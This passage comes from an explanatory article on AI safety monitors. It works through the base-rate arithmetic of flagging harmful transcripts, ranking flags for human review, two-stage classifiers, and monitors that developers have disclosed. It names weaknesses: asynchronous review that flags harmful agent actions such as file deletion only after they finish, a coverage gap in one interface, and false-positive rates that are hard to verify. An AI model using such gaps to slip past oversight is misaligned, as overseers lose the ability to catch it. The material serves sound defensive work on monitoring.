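| 20% | 0.01% | 20 | about 1,000 | 1 in 51 | 85 hours |

The first threshold finds four times as many harmful transcripts but would occupy about 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. The second needs about 11. Bayes' rule explains why the false-positive rate matters so much:

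$$\frac{\text{true flags}}{\text{false flags}} = \frac{\text{harmful transcripts}}{\text{ordinary transcripts}} \times \frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

The first ratio on the right is about 1 in 100,000. For half of all flags to be correct, the detection rate would have to be 100,000 times the false-positive rate. A monitor that detects 20% of harmful transcripts could wrongly flag at most two in every million ordinary transcripts.

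Blocking on the score alone would therefore refuse about 1,250 requests for each harmful one at the first threshold, and 51 at the second. Even the second threshold would be hard to defend to customers, and because it detects 20% of harmful transcripts, it would miss 80 a day.

Ranking makes better use of the same score. A team that reads the 1,020 highest-scoring transcripts each day would find about 20 harmful ones a day. If it read 1,020 random transcripts a day, it would find one harmful transcript about every 100 days. Ranking also keeps the team's workload constant if traffic grows or the scores drift, although the quality of the ranking may change.

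A second classifier can check the larger number of flags from the first threshold. Suppose it detects 90% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary ones. If it ran on all traffic, it would produce 90 true flags and 10,000 false ones. If it ran only on the transcripts that the likelihood score flags, it would process 1% of the traffic and produce 72 true flags and about 100 false ones.

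This calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If the classifier is also less accurate on improbable text and wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary transcripts it receives, it would produce 5,000 false flags. The two stages would still save compute, as the entropy detector did by reducing calls to Llama Guard.

The detection rates here are assumptions, and 80% is generous for harmful replies to which the model assigns high likelihood. A false-positive rate of 0.01% is difficult to verify. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's main test had 1,012 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm would have meant a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

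### What developers have disclosed

The monitors that developers described in 2025 and 2026 mostly evaluate what a text means or what an agent is doing. Anthropic's classifiers process conversations, and Google DeepMind's first-stage classifier processes the model's internal activations.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for consequential steps, such as deleting files or transferring sensitive data, that may depart from the user's instructions. It works asynchronously, so a harmful action may be complete before the system flags it. It can block further execution for some requests but only sends an alert for others. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions. The system does not cover requests through Chat Completions, one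 of OpenAI's two main interfaces for text.

Internally, OpenAI monitors the full record of what GPT-6 Astra and similar models do, including their chains of thought. Since October 2026, customers of its agent service have also been able to have a model approve or deny an agent's requests to use tools, based on the intent expressed in the conversation and the risk.

None of these OpenAI descriptions mentions a likelihood signal. Google DeepMind has published results for a perplexity filter, which Shi and colleagues tested on Gemini, but only as one of several experimental defences.
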